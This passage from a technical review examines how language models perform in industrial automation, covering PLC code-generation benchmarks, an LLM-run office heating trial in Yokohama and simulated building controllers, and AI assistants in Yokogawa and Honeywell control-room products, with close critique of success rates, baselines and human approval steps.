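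The number of signals may contribute to this drop, as well as competition for shared equipment. The hard motion tasks have 128 input and output signals on average, against nine for the easy ones, so there is more to get wrong. When Kim and colleagues doubled the time allowed for finishing, GPT-5.5's success rate rose by only 1.34 percentage points, which suggests that most of the unsuccessful programs were stuck or wrong rather than too slow.

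Two checks support the benchmark's scoring. A reference program succeeded without a violation in all 473 cases, so every task can be completed within the rules, and each of 542 deliberately faulty programs registered a violation of the rule it was meant to break. But nobody has compared the simulator with physical equipment, and it does not model contact forces or bending parts. The violation rates measure breaches of the benchmark's rules and do not estimate how often a real machine would hurt someone.

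### The Execution Gap

The last column of the table measures how often a program that looks acceptable before it runs then goes wrong with the machine attached:

Execution Gap = |A ∩ (F ∪ W)| / |A|

A is the set of cases whose program passed the entry check, F is the set of task failures and W is the set of cases with a safety violation. The entry check parses the code and confirms that it declares the right inputs and outputs. For GPT-5.5, A contains 1,393 cases:

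- 873 succeeded without a violation.
- 16 succeeded but committed a violation on the way.
- 289 failed without a violation.
- 215 failed and also committed a violation.

The gap is therefore (16 + 289 + 215) / 1,393 = 520 / 1,393 = 37.33%. The 215 cases belong to both F and W, and the union includes them only once.

The gap excludes programs that fail the entry check, so a low gap doesn't necessarily mean a better model. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a gap of 30.68%, but only 1,170 of its 1,419 cases passed the check. Across all 1,419 cases, GPT-5.5 succeeded without a violation in 61.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 57.2%.

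The entry check is also weaker than a full compiler, but even programs that pass a full compiler can behave incorrectly. When Kim and colleagues tested AutoPLC with GPT-5.5, CODESYS compiled AutoPLC's programs for 94 of the 100 tasks. Of the 452 cases with those programs, 179 (40%) still ended in a failure, a violation or both.

### A gripper that lifts too early, and a signal that never comes

Kim and colleagues illustrate the gap with a gripper that has to hold a part before a lift raises it. The generated program closes the gripper, waits for a fixed time and starts the lift. In simplified form, with a wait of 150 milliseconds chosen for illustration:

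`Grip := TRUE; Wait(IN := Grip, PT := T#150ms); IF Wait.Q THEN Lift := TRUE; END_IF;`

In one of PLCWorld's gripping tasks, the gripper may take from 0.10 to 0.20 seconds to close. This program works if the gripper takes 0.12 seconds, but if it takes 0.18 seconds, the lift rises while the gripper is still closing and leaves the part behind.

The program compiles and satisfies the property that the lift never starts before the command to grip. It can also pass a test with prerecorded inputs, because no part has to move. Only the simulated machine, whose gripper takes time to close, reveals that the lift can start before the part is held. Waiting for the sensor that detects a held part fixes the program, with `IF Holding THEN Lift := TRUE; END_IF;`.

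A program from Agents4PLC failed for a different reason. It had to release a part onto a receiver, and according to the task description, input X22 confirms that the receiver has the part. The code treated X22 as a signal that the receiver was ready, and kept the gripper closed until X22 turned on. But X22 could not turn on until the gripper opened, so the gripper held the part for the full 1,600 scans in all three test conditions.

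This program had passed formal verification. In Agents4PLC, the model writes the properties from the task description without seeing the code, which should make them an independent check. But the model misread X22 in the same way when writing the code and the properties, and one property required X22 to be on whenever the gripper opened before completion. The model checker had no information about the machine, so it treated X22 as an input that could turn on at any moment, and under that assumption the code satisfied the properties.

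A positive verification result was still a good sign that a program worked. Agents4PLC verified its programs for 11 tasks, and those programs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases with no safety violations. The three conditions of the release task would account for all three failures. The 11 tasks may well have been easier than average, though, because the checker ran out of time on 69 others.

### Why SemaPLC's lead disappears in PLCWorld

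SemaPLC, the KUKA-linked harness that compiles, runs and repairs a model's code, performed better than three older systems in its developers' own tests. Tu and colleagues ran the comparison with seven language models on 117 isolated tasks and 65 tasks inside existing projects.

An isolated program passes if a model checker confirms at least 80% of its properties. Each task has about five properties, so a program can pass while violating one. The in-project score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many outputs match those of a hidden reference program in up to six scenarios. Code that does not run scores zero. The table lists these results alongside PLCWorld's success rates.

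| System | Isolated, mean of 7 models | Isolated, GPT-5.5 | In-project, mean of 7 models | In-project, GPT-5.5 | PLCWorld, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the system's checks | 55.3 | 71.8 | not tested | not tested | 61.1 |
| LLM4PLC | 30.2 | 44.4 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 57.9 |
| AutoPLC | 62.4 | 79.5 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 63.0 |
| Agents4PLC | 63.9 | 78.6 | 30.3 | 63.6 | 52.9 |
| SemaPLC | 72.6 | 82.1 | 52.2 | 65.4 | 55.4 |

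The choice of model explains part of the difference. SemaPLC's large average lead comes mainly from weaker models. With GPT-5.5, the only model that PLCWorld used for these systems, SemaPLC led the next best system by 2.6 points on isolated tasks and 1.8 points in projects. Tu and colleagues did not repeat their runs, so margins this small could be chance. CycleBench shows the same pattern for Chen and colleagues' own method, CycleGen, which writes five programs, repairs their compile errors and selects one using tests that the model wrote beforehand. CycleGen raised the pass rate of Qwen3-Coder-Next by 15 points but that of GPT-5.5 by only 2.

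SemaPLC also gains much of its advantage by fixing code that would not run. Tu and colleagues added its checks one at a time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the in-project tasks. The score rose from 23.1 with no checks to 30.3 with the specification review, 43.7 once compiling was added, and 54.1 once live test runs were added. Over the same steps, the share of output checks that failed because the program did not build or run fell from 33.4% to 3.3%. The share that failed because of a wrong value rose from 2.1% to 24.4%, because programs that had not run before could now produce wrong answers. GPT-5.5's code needs much less of this fixing. In the PLCWorld run used for comparison, 97% of its cases passed the entry check without help.

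The most important difference is probably that SemaPLC tests programs without the machine they control. It forces the test inputs, so a test can switch on a signal like X22 without revealing that the machine would not have produced it. In PLCWorld, the final program passed SemaPLC's own checks for 89 of the 100 tasks. Those programs succeeded in only 242 of 414 cases (58%) and caused safety violations in 81.

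These results do not show that SemaPLC makes GPT-5.5 worse. Its success rate in PLCWorld was 5.7 points below the matched run of GPT-5.5 alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 13.9 points below to 2.2 above. On medium material-handling tasks, SemaPLC raised success from 85% to 95% and eliminated violations, while on hard ones success fell from 29% to 10%. Kim and colleagues tested an adaptation of the public version, and their tasks had no existing project to draw on, which removed one of SemaPLC's strengths. Still, it used a median of 524,000 tokens per task on a sample of 18, against 12,000 for GPT-5.5 alone, and one would expect a clear improvement from so many more tokens.

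A reconstruction of SemaPLC in CycleBench did even worse. With GPT-4o it passed 45.85% of the tasks, against 72.76% for GPT-4o alone. Chen and colleagues limited it to 12 model calls per task, which may have been too few. Its approval was meaningful in this test, since 69 of the 75 programs it accepted were correct, but it failed to approve another 69 correct programs.

### Spec2Control's high scores

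ABB's Spec2Control has the highest published figures, but the test did not run the code. Koziolek and colleagues gave it descriptions of ten plants, including a refinery, a paper mill and a steelworks, divided into 65 sections. With GPT-5, it chose the right control strategy in every section. It correctly made 98.6% of the connections belonging to those strategies and got 168 of 173 alarm settings right (97.1%). In the other five, it left out a specified value or added one that was not in the description.

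These scores cover the main structure of each diagram but not what Koziolek and colleagues call "glue logic", the Boolean conditions, timers and arithmetic between the main blocks. There are many valid ways to write this logic, so comparing it with a single reference would be unfair, but it includes many of the conditions that stop a pump or hold a valve shut. A language model also wrote the plant descriptions, from textbooks and diagrams, and experienced engineers checked them, so they are probably tidier than what customers send. In ABB's commercial trials, the quality was reportedly the same for self-contained sections with one strategy and no sequences.

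Tu and colleagues adapted their 65 in-project tasks from these same ten plants, and the best score with any model was 65.4. The two figures come from different systems, so the difference between them is not meaningful. The 98.6% is the share of connections that were correct, not the chance that a section works.

Spec2Control avoids one known source of errors by using ordinary software to write the function block diagram file. *Generation of PLC Code using Large Language Models* (2026) compared several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, and found them less reliable at writing these diagrams than Structured Text, because a diagram file contains many cross-references that have to match.

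### Newer models and missing facts

PLCWorld, CycleBench and the SemaPLC evaluation tested OpenAI models only up to GPT-5.5, and stronger models, including the GPT-6 models, have appeared since. The newer models could perform much better. In PLCWorld, success rose from 2.2% with GPT-4o to 62.6% with GPT-5.5, although much of that rise came from more programs passing the entry check. A current model would very likely do better on the hard tasks, but these results don't show how much better, or whether safety violations would also fall.

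A better model will not supply facts missing from its instructions. PLCWorld's task descriptions explain what every sensor means and how quickly each device responds, but Kersting and Benndorf found that a real installation's documents may omit such details. They connected a coding assistant to a small machine that sorts metal discs by colour, and gave it the list of inputs and outputs, the signal names and parts of the existing program. They still had to explain where the disc magazines were, what a magazine's sensor reads when the magazine is loaded, and in what order the discs pass the actuators. In their experience, agents often write correct code only when they know how the plant is physically arranged.

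## What have language models done in real buildings?

Most research on control by language models has been done in simulators, even though heating and cooling are a natural place to try it. Rooms respond slowly, and a poor setpoint usually makes people uncomfortable before it damages anything. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies, of which four included a short trial in a real building and none reported sustained use. Two of the four describe the same experiment in a Japanese office, the only one in the review in which a language model chose the heating settings for people at work.

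### The office in Yokohama

Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Office-in-the-Loop*, report an experiment in a rented office of 322 square metres in Yokohama. The team came from Mitsubishi Electric, which makes air-conditioning equipment, and the Matsuo Institute. The office was a single room with seven HVAC units, and about 19 people worked there on an average day. The experiment ran in two periods in early 2024, from 15 January to 9 February and from 26 February to 8 March, and compared three ways of choosing the temperature:

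- In the baseline, every unit stayed at 23 °C in automatic mode. A unit started heating or cooling when the temperature had been 1.5 °C away from the setpoint for three minutes.
- In the text version, OpenAI's GPT-4 chose a setting for each unit from sensor readings and the occupants' comfort votes.
- In the image version, GPT-4 also received a description of a floor plan that showed where people were and which areas were warm. A related model that accepts images, GPT-4V, wrote the description.

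The model made a new decision every two hours between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. In the text version, a decision went as follows:

1. Sensors recorded the temperature around each unit, the sunlight and the outdoor temperature. Occupants rated how they felt on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (comfortable) to +3 (hot).
2. A formula estimated each unit's power use as P = 3 kW × (D₁ + D₂)/2. D is 1 for an hour in which the setpoint is at least 1.5 °C above the room temperature, and 0 otherwise. A unit set to 22 °C in an area that stays at 20 °C for the first hour and reaches 21 °C in the second gets an estimate of 1.5 kW.
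3. Software put all of this into a prompt that gave the model the role of an HVAC manager. The prompt also listed earlier settings, each with the temperature, votes and estimated power two hours later, so that the model could take account of how the room had responded.
4. GPT-4 answered the same prompt ten times, and the system kept the most frequent setting for each unit. The prompt asked for temperatures within a range, such as 18 to 26 °C.
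5. Human operators checked the settings.
6. People entered the settings by hand at the thermostats, and each unit's own controller then worked towards its new target.

On 29 February, for example, people in one area voted −1, slightly cold, and the model set their unit to 20 °C. The next vote was 0, and the model switched the unit off. The unit stayed off after a vote of 0.6.

GPT-4 was formally an adviser on the scale of authority levels, because people carried out its decisions, but in practice it worked much like a supervisor. Sawada and colleagues suggest that a larger building could automate this last step by having the model write its settings in a structured format for the building management system. That would remove the operators' check unless another check replaced it. The temperature range was only an instruction in the prompt, which a model can fail to follow, so an automatic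 version would need ordinary software to reject settings outside the range.

The researchers used ten repetitions because the model's arithmetic was unreliable. In a preliminary trial, they gave GPT-4 four imaginary rooms at 19, 23, 25 and 20 °C and asked it to cool them to 22 °C. It answered −30, −20, −60 and −20, on a scale where −100 is the strongest cooling. It therefore cooled the 19 °C room, which was already too cold, harder than the 23 °C room. Only about 30% of the trials ranked the rooms consistently.

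When the researchers gave later models the recorded data, the middle half of the answers still spanned about 2 °C, depending on the model. Asking a model to justify each temperature from the data made its answers more consistent. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, a single answer then fell within 0.5 °C of the average of ten ordinary answers 92% of the time. This figure measures only how consistent the answers are, not whether the settings waste energy.

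### What "up to 47.92%" means

The abstract of the Yokohama study reports energy savings of "up to 47.92%", which is the average for the text version, not its best day. Sawada and colleagues measured 82.40 kWh a day for the baseline, 42.92 kWh for the text version and 53.58 kWh for the image version, which saved 34.97%. The average saving across the two versions, weighted equally, was about 41%. The gap between an "up to" figure and the average can be much larger. Schneider Electric's AI room controllers saved "as much as 15%" in field trials but 5% on average, according to Facilities Dive.

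The small number of days is a bigger concern. The regression table implies about 29 days of data, and the text version ran on 13 of them. Since consumption averaged 54.1 kWh a day over the whole experiment, the baseline probably ran on only five or six days. A few unusual days could shift its average considerably.

Weather does not seem to explain the result. Sawada and colleagues used a regression to adjust for outdoor temperature and the number of occupants, and the estimated saving in the text version rose from 39.5 to 49.5 kWh a day (95% confidence interval 41.4 to 57.6). The estimate rose because the days with the model were apparently roughly 1.5 °C colder than the baseline days.

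The occupants were also more comfortable. For each round of votes, the researchers calculated the root mean square, R = √(Σx²/n), where x is the vote from an area and n is the number of areas with a vote. Squaring makes "too hot" and "too cold" count equally, so votes of −1, 0 and +2 give √(5/3) ≈ 1.29. The average R fell from 1.18 with the baseline to 0.87 with the text version, a 26% improvement. However, there were few votes early in the morning, and some areas had many more votes than others. The people who set the thermostats also almost certainly noticed when the model was in control, which may have influenced their votes.

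The text version had no information about where people were, so it could switch off a unit beside occupants who had not voted. The image version had a floor plan showing where people were. On 5 February, with 1 °C outside, it kept a window area at 20 °C without any votes because the plan showed people there. Some of the text version's extra saving may therefore have come from turning off the heating around people who had not voted.

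The settings suggest where most of the energy went. On 7 March, the text version started the day with all seven units on, set to 20 or 22 °C. By 4 p.m., when the room was between 23 and 26 °C, it had switched four off and left the other three at 20 °C. The baseline would have kept all seven in automatic mode at 23 °C. Under its 1.5 °C rule, a unit in an area at 25 °C would have started cooling even though it was winter, possibly while another unit in the same room was heating.

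A caretaker could apply much of this strategy without a language model by setting the units to 20 °C and switching them off wherever the room is warm enough. The experiment did not test such a rule, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from GPT-4's judgement and how much from abandoning a wasteful setting. The power estimates in the prompt probably contributed little, since their rank correlation with measured consumption was only 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement.

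Running the models cost at most $3.62 a day, and newer ones should be cheaper for the same work. Sawada and colleagues gave the recorded data to several later models and projected savings of 40% to 51%. They calculated these figures from how often each model would have switched units on or off, without using those decisions to control a building.

### Giving the arithmetic to another controller

GPT-4's trouble with the four imaginary rooms suggests dividing the work differently, with the language model narrowing or selecting the options and a numerical controller doing the optimising. Zhong, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control Framework Integrating Large Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, tested one such design in a simulation of an office in Hebei, China. They calibrated the simulator with sensor and occupancy data from the real building but never ran the controller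 there.

The office has seven zones, each with a fan that has four speeds, including off. Every five minutes the controller chooses one of 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations of speeds. An RL controller learns by trying combinations, and most of them are poor, such as strong cooling in an empty room. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a language model on records of how people had operated the building. For each zone, the model lists the speeds that seem reasonable for the current conditions. If it lists three speeds in three zones, two speeds in another three and all four in the last, 3³ × 2³ × 4 = 864 combinations remain. The RL controller then picks the combination with the highest expected reward from those.

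On a representative day, the model kept an average of 18% of the 16,384 combinations, and between 5% and 42% at any one time. Picking at random from the combinations it kept used 22% less energy than picking at random from all of them, and reduced predicted discomfort by 24%.

| Controller in the simulated office | Occupants predicted to be dissatisfied (%) | Energy (kWh per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone (Llama 3, 8 billion parameters) | 27.7 | 134.5 |
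| Language model alone (Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters) | 15.6 | 157.4 |
| Best RL controller for comfort, alone | 12.0 | 157.1 |
| Language model and RL combined | 7.3 | 140.9 |

The smallest model used the least energy, but only because it left more than a quarter of the occupants dissatisfied. The combination was the only controller that kept dissatisfaction below the 10% that comfort standards usually accept. All the language models in the table are old or small, so it gives little evidence of what a current model could do alone. The table also omits conventional schedules and MPC, so it does not show how much energy the office would save over the controls such a building normally has.

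Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, use a language model to choose between controllers. In their simulated house, four reinforcement learning controllers each propose a heat-pump setting every five minutes. The model receives the proposals, the indoor temperature, price forecasts and the reward each proposal would earn in the next step. It selects one proposal or blends two. For example, blending proposals of 0.8 and 0.2 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the model's output is invalid twice in a row, the system uses a fixed choice among the four controllers, so the heat pump always gets a usable command.

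The best version's reward was up to 5.1% higher than that of the best RL controller alone. The reward combines comfort with electricity cost, so this does not mean a 5.1% energy saving. The language model already receives each proposal's next-step reward, so a single line of ordinary code could pick the highest one. The benchmark compares the language models with the individual RL controllers, which the researchers had not tuned separately, so it does not show how much the language model adds over that line of code.

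Some published studies are further from practice than their labels suggest. Neubauer and colleagues describe a language-model system for controlling a large hospital's chillers. The system saved 1.9% compared with an expert's control policy. Its developers called the work a field study, but their methods section describes a simulation calibrated to the hospital's plant. The system took about two seconds per decision, which is fast enough for chillers controlled in steps of minutes.

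Another design uses the language model as an engineering tool and removes it before the building runs. Hu and colleagues, whose work Neubauer and colleagues summarise, had a model generate conventional proportional-integral controllers, which use the PID formula without its derivative term. The model worked from a Brick description, a standard machine-readable list of a building's equipment and how it connects. The researchers tested the controllers in BOPTEST, a simulated test environment for buildings.

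More recently, researchers have also trained language models specifically for building control. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the language model itself for buildings where the controller adjusts the airflow to several zones.

### Models that converse, and models that can act

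Many language models in buildings answer technicians' questions rather than change setpoints. A technician may ask which of several thousand cryptically named sensors belongs to a particular fan, or why a chiller is using too much power. These tools have often used more real data than the control systems have. In one study that Neubauer and colleagues review, a model with access to reference documents diagnosed faults in past records from a real office with 89% accuracy. In another, an agent using GPT-4o corrected a deliberately introduced sensor error in a laboratory HVAC system, which reduced the temperature error of a computer model of the system from 1.04 to 0.30 °C. Neither study had a language model run a building.

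Success with one kind of equipment does not always transfer to another. Fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 29.5% to nearly 100% on a standard set of faults in air-handling units, the machines that heat, cool and circulate a building's air. The same approach needed separate training for chillers.

He and Jazizadeh (2025), in *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents*, built a home-energy agent on GPT-4o that answers questions, turns appliances on and off, and creates schedules. Before acting, it retrieves a list of the devices in the house and their current states, which should stop it from trying to control appliances that don't exist. The researchers tested it with 120 requests, using a month of recorded energy data from each of four American homes. The test only simulated control, because the devices were entries in a file.

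The agent was right in 97% of tasks that involved remembering preferences, 86% of device-control tasks, 77% of energy analyses and 74% of scheduling tasks, but only 49% of cost estimates. Wrong cost estimates would matter less in a real home than device-control errors, some of which might leave the heating off overnight.

The memory feature also lets a conversation affect later control decisions. If a user asks for a lower air-conditioning temperature after 10 p.m., the agent may store this as a daily preference. Users can edit or delete these entries, but someone who meant the request for only that evening first has to notice that the agent stored it.

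Trane's BrainBox AI, Johnson Controls, Honeywell and Siemens all sell AI products for buildings, but the label "AI" does not show whether a language model in such a product only converses or also changes setpoints. That depends on which component has permission to write to the building management system and whether a person has to approve each change. A single product can contain a numerical optimiser that adjusts the equipment and a chat assistant that explains the adjustments. In that case the assistant would be an adviser, and any energy saving would come mainly from the optimiser. Schneider's room controllers run what the company calls an "edge AI" model, a term that means the model runs on the device itself and does not imply a language model.

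Neubauer and colleagues found no peer-reviewed study up to March 2026 that documented a building in which a language model routinely changes setpoints. They excluded vendor demonstrations because they could not assess the results adequately, so their review leaves open whether any of these companies has such a deployment.

### Similar savings without a language model

The Yokohama result looks less exceptional beside field tests of other methods. One such method is ASHRAE Guideline 36, a set of standard control sequences from the American society of heating and cooling engineers. One of its techniques, "trim and respond", is ordinary programmed logic that gradually moves a setpoint to save energy and moves it back when enough zones request more heating, cooling or air. *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* measured a 45% reduction in average hourly HVAC energy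 use in a test building at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, compared with conventional control.

Occupancy sensors can achieve something similar. *A longitudinal field study of sensor-driven occupancy-centric HVAC controls* followed an office in the southern United States for 13 months. Sensors in floor mats counted people, motion detectors showed whether a room was in use, and the control system adjusted temperature and ventilation to match.

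The table also includes an MPC trial by Blum and colleagues, which Sawada and colleagues cite, and an RL trial by Silvestri and colleagues, which Zhong and colleagues cite.

| Method | Where it ran | Reported energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, text version | Occupied office in Yokohama, 13 winter days | 48% |
| GPT-4, image version | The same office | 35% |
| MPC | Real office, two months | 40% |
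| RL | Real building | About 40% |
| Guideline 36 sequences | Test building at Oak Ridge | 45% |
| Occupancy sensors | Office in the southern US, 13 months | 43% on workdays, 55% on weekends and holidays |

The percentage savings in this table are not a reliable way to rank the controllers. A saving is S = 1 − E/B, where E is the energy used with the new method and B the energy used with the old one, so a wasteful baseline can raise S as much as a good controller can. For example, if controller X uses 50 kWh a day in a building where the old settings used 100, it saves 50%. Controller Y uses only 45 kWh in the same building and the same weather, but its developers compare it with a careful schedule that uses 60. Its saving is therefore only 25%, even though it is the better controller.

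The same arithmetic applies to Yokohama. If the caretaker's rule of setting 20 °C and switching off warm areas had used 50 kWh a day, a figure chosen only for illustration, GPT-4's 42.92 kWh would have been a saving of 14%. That is less than a third of the headline saving, for the same method in the same office.

Baselines differ in other ways too. An office that is half empty on Fridays can save more energy with occupancy sensors than a full one, and the high weekend figure in the 13-month study probably reflects how much energy the building used when hardly anyone was there. Results from a few weeks of winter heating don't show how much a system would save on summer cooling. Comfort matters as well, because any controller can save energy by heating or cooling too little, as the smallest model did in the Hebei simulation. An owner also can't add the percentages together, because if occupancy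 sensors already switch off the heating in empty areas, a language model that does the same saves nothing more there.

A fair comparison would run the controllers in the same building, alternate them at random through at least one season and require the same level of comfort from each. The nearest equivalent for language models comes from simulations, where every controller can be tested under identical weather. *Exploring Gen-AI applications in building research and industry* (2024) summarises a test by Ahn and colleagues in which ChatGPT reduced a simulated office's energy use by 16.8% over three days, while a reinforcement learning controller reduced it by 24.1%. In another simulation, described by Sawada and colleagues, GPT-4 performed about as well as reinforcement learning but worse than model predictive control.

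These models date from 2023, and current ones would probably choose better settings. Even then, they needed less preparation. The RL controller in Ahn's test needed 500 rounds of training for that particular building, while ChatGPT needed none. A small office owner who would never pay an engineer to build an MPC model might still be better off with a language model, which saves somewhat less but needs only a prompt and a few sensors.

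## What do language models do in process plants and control rooms?

In refineries, chemical works and power stations, a handful of operators supervise each unit from a control room. In the control-room products that vendors now sell, language models mostly explain alarms, search procedures and turn written instructions into checklists. Some chemical plants do let AI control valves, but the best-documented case uses reinforcement learning (RL), not a language model. Vendors advertise both language models and RL controllers as "agents" and sometimes combine them in one product.

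### Yokogawa's AI moves valves without a language model

Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), an announcement in Japanese, gives 19 November 2026 as the date when CENTUM, the company's distributed control system, went on sale with AI functions as standard. One function, AI Control, runs inside the field controller, which also runs the plant's PID loops. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), operators watch it on their usual screens, much as they watch a PID loop. AI agents write the articles on this French news site, so its details deserve some caution. Another function, AI Estimation, uses temperatures, pressures and flows to estimate quantities that are hard to measure directly, such as a concentration.

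The product grew out of a trial that Yokogawa (2022) ran with the chemical company JSR. A distillation column at a JSR plant separated two substances with similar boiling points. Rain or snow could suddenly upset the column, and neither PID nor model-based control could handle this, so operators set the valves by hand. The AI took over the valves and had to hold the liquid at a suitable level, keep the product within specification and use as much waste heat as possible.

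A simple reward that combines these goals might be

*r* = −w₁·(*h* − *h*₀)² − w₂·*q* − w₃·*s*

where *h* is the liquid level, *h*₀ its target, *q* the amount of product outside the specification and *s* the amount of fresh steam. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ settle the trade-offs. If w₃ is too large, for example, the controller will save steam at the expense of quality.

Yokogawa and JSR went through four stages before the AI ran the column:

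1. They built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller in it.
2. They ran the trained controller on past operating data, including data from past problems, to see what it would have done.
3. They gave it live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.
4. They connected it to the control system, kept the existing interlocks and other safety functions, and planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

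The AI then controlled the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with essentially no human intervention, and JSR shipped the product. The project took 18 months. JSR's business became part of ENEOS Materials, which formally adopted the system after about a year of operation. The company told Yokogawa (2023) that the system had run stably through the seasons and regular maintenance. Le Fil IA reports that the system controls two valves and uses 40% less steam than manual operation did.

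On the scale of authority levels, this AI is a direct controller because it chooses the valve positions. It has a fixed set of numerical inputs and two outputs, so engineers can test it on a good part of the conditions it will face by replaying old data. They could also replay data through a language model, but if the model also reads operators' messages and maintenance notes, old data would cover much less of its possible input.

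Le Fil IA also describes several coordinated "agents" that control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. These are RL controllers too. Automation World's *NISCO And Huawei Scale Industrial AI For Predictive Maintenance* (2026) describes a "Steel Large Model" that combines industrial AI, digital twins and predictive analytics. The name's similarity to "large language model" does not show that a language model affects how the steelworks runs.

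### Where the language model sits in Honeywell's Experion Cognition

Honeywell's Experion Cognition is harder to classify than Yokogawa's product. Honeywell (2026) introduced it on 9 June 2026 as part of its distributed control system, Experion PKS, and planned to start selling it in the third quarter. Honeywell had already demonstrated it live, as a proof of concept, at the petrochemical company Borouge's Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi. In the announcement, Honeywell promises both recommendations and "automated decisions" and describes agents that act on the operator's behalf, but does not mention a language model.

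Borouge's announcement, published by Zawya, adds that the proof of concept built on trials in 2025 and took place in live production. On its website, Borouge refers to "Agentic AI" and machine learning. None of these documents discloses whether a language model ran at Ruwais, which equipment the agents could change or what the operators had to approve. Borouge's performance figures describe only a "potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20%.

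Honeywell's staff said at the company's 2026 user conference in Phoenix that Experion Cognition contains a small language model, according to Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026). The model runs on a graphics processor at the plant without an internet connection. Its main task, done before anything goes wrong, is to turn the plant's written procedures into work instructions that the software can follow. If a procedure isn't written down, the system interviews an engineer who knows it. Process experts verify each result before operators can use it. Colin Hams, who manages the product, said that Honeywell does not generate the instructions "on the fly at runtime" because AI can hallucinate.

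Suppose a procedure reads, "If the drum level stays low, check the transmitter, then reduce the product flow." A work instruction needs a number for "low", a waiting time for "stays" and an amount for "reduce". If the procedure doesn't contain them, the model has to get them from a person or guess. A guessed level of 20% looks the same on the screen as a figure from the plant's design, so the expert checking the instruction has to know where each number came from.

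The language model is one part of a larger system. The table draws on the conference report and on Control Global's *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder* (2025), which describes a demonstration of an earlier version.

| Part | Function | Kind of AI | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge capture | Turns procedures and interviews into work instructions | Small language model | Process experts verify every instruction |
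| Sensor malfunction agent | Flags sensors that freeze or drift within their normal range | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for this agent |
| Process anomaly agent | Searches past data for complex deviations | Machine learning, type not disclosed | Not disclosed for this agent |
| Process condition agent | Applies fixed rules | None needed | Process experts verify the situations it covers |
| Chat (2025 demonstration) | Answers questions and accepts instructions | Probably a language model | The assistant asks the user to confirm an action |

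Experion Cognition can also act on the process. In Control Global's example, a sensor has drifted and the system automatically replaces its value with a calculated one. This changes what the controller does. Suppose a tank has a level setpoint of 50% and its sensor is stuck at 50% while the true level has risen to 70%. The PID controller computes an error of 50 − 50 = 0 and leaves the outlet valve alone. Once the software substitutes 70%, the error becomes −20 and the controller opens the valve.

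If the sensor was right and the calculated value is 20 points too high, the controller drains the tank until the calculated level is 50% and the true level is 30%. It would do the same if somebody lowered the setpoint to 30%. Software that can replace a measurement therefore has at least the authority of a supervisor, even if it never writes a setpoint. The conference report does not link the language model to this function, and a numerical model could easily calculate the replacement value.

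Honeywell's descriptions of the operator's role don't quite agree. Hams presented the sensor swap as automatic, while his colleague Graeme Laycock said that the system makes changes "OK'd by the user", who can pause it and review its proposed actions. Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* (2026) quotes Laycock as adding that the operator is still in control. The descriptions could both be true if a plant approves some kinds of action in advance and others as they arise. But approving a rule in advance is a much weaker check than reviewing conditions in the plant before each change, and Honeywell has not disclosed which arrangement Ruwais used.

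CISA and ASD's ACSC described language models as typically found in business networks, levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model, but Honeywell puts Experion Cognition on separate hardware at level 3, the site's operations network, and allows it at level 2, next to the operators' stations. Honeywell keeps the AI software apart from the basic control software so that a plant can update one without disturbing the other. This separation protects the controllers from a crash or a heavy computing load in the AI layer, but not from a wrong value that the AI layer has permission to send.

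Honeywell also offers an engineering tool called "Vibe Engineering". An engineer can ask for a fourth boiler modelled on the third, for example, and generative AI drafts the piping diagrams, control strategies, operator screens and test scripts. Honeywell expects this to take days instead of weeks. The AI could also copy a mistake in the third boiler's logic to the fourth and write test scripts that the faulty logic would pass.

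### Assistants that explain alarms and stalled start-ups

Operators can receive many alarms within a few minutes, often from one cause. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, now part of Experion Cognition, helps them choose a response. According to Control Global, the software works in three steps. First, it builds a knowledge graph, a map of how the plant's equipment and documents are related. A trained AI model then identifies possible responses, and a language model puts them into plain words.

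Digital Refining reports that Honeywell's alarm guidance for the oil company Chevron searches past plant data for patterns of alarms and for the operator actions that brought the process back to normal. This can preserve the knowledge of people about to retire, but it can also identify the wrong action as the fix. If most small upsets settle by themselves within ten minutes, almost anything an operator did in that time will appear to have worked.

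Human approval is the main safeguard against such errors. Honeywell's brochure *Experion Operations Assistant* describes a workflow in which a senior operator or other expert approves each analysis and recommendation, and operators see only approved ones. The language model could still introduce errors if it rephrases approved guidance each time an operator asks, for example by dropping a "not" or reversing two steps. The brochure does not explain whether approval covers the final wording.

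Chevron has deployed the alarm guidance and reports faster and more consistent responses, according to Control Global's account of the Phoenix conference. TotalEnergies uses alerts that predict disturbances in its steam supply, and ADNOC Gas tried the sensor and anomaly agents in late 2025. Industry EMEA reports that the software predicted alarms about five to ten minutes ahead in the Chevron and TotalEnergies pilots. A language model that takes 20 seconds to explain a prediction would leave the operator most of that time. Honeywell has not published how many alarms the software missed or how many of its predictions were false. The rate of false predictions matters because operators soon ignore a system that often gives false warnings.

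Emerson, a large American control vendor, is more open about its use of language models. Emerson's *Meet the Ovation Sequence Assistant Agent* (2026) describes an assistant for start-up and shutdown. The assistant runs on the company's own large language models, inside the plant's closed network. It is one of a group of agents for power and water plants that Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) reported on in July.

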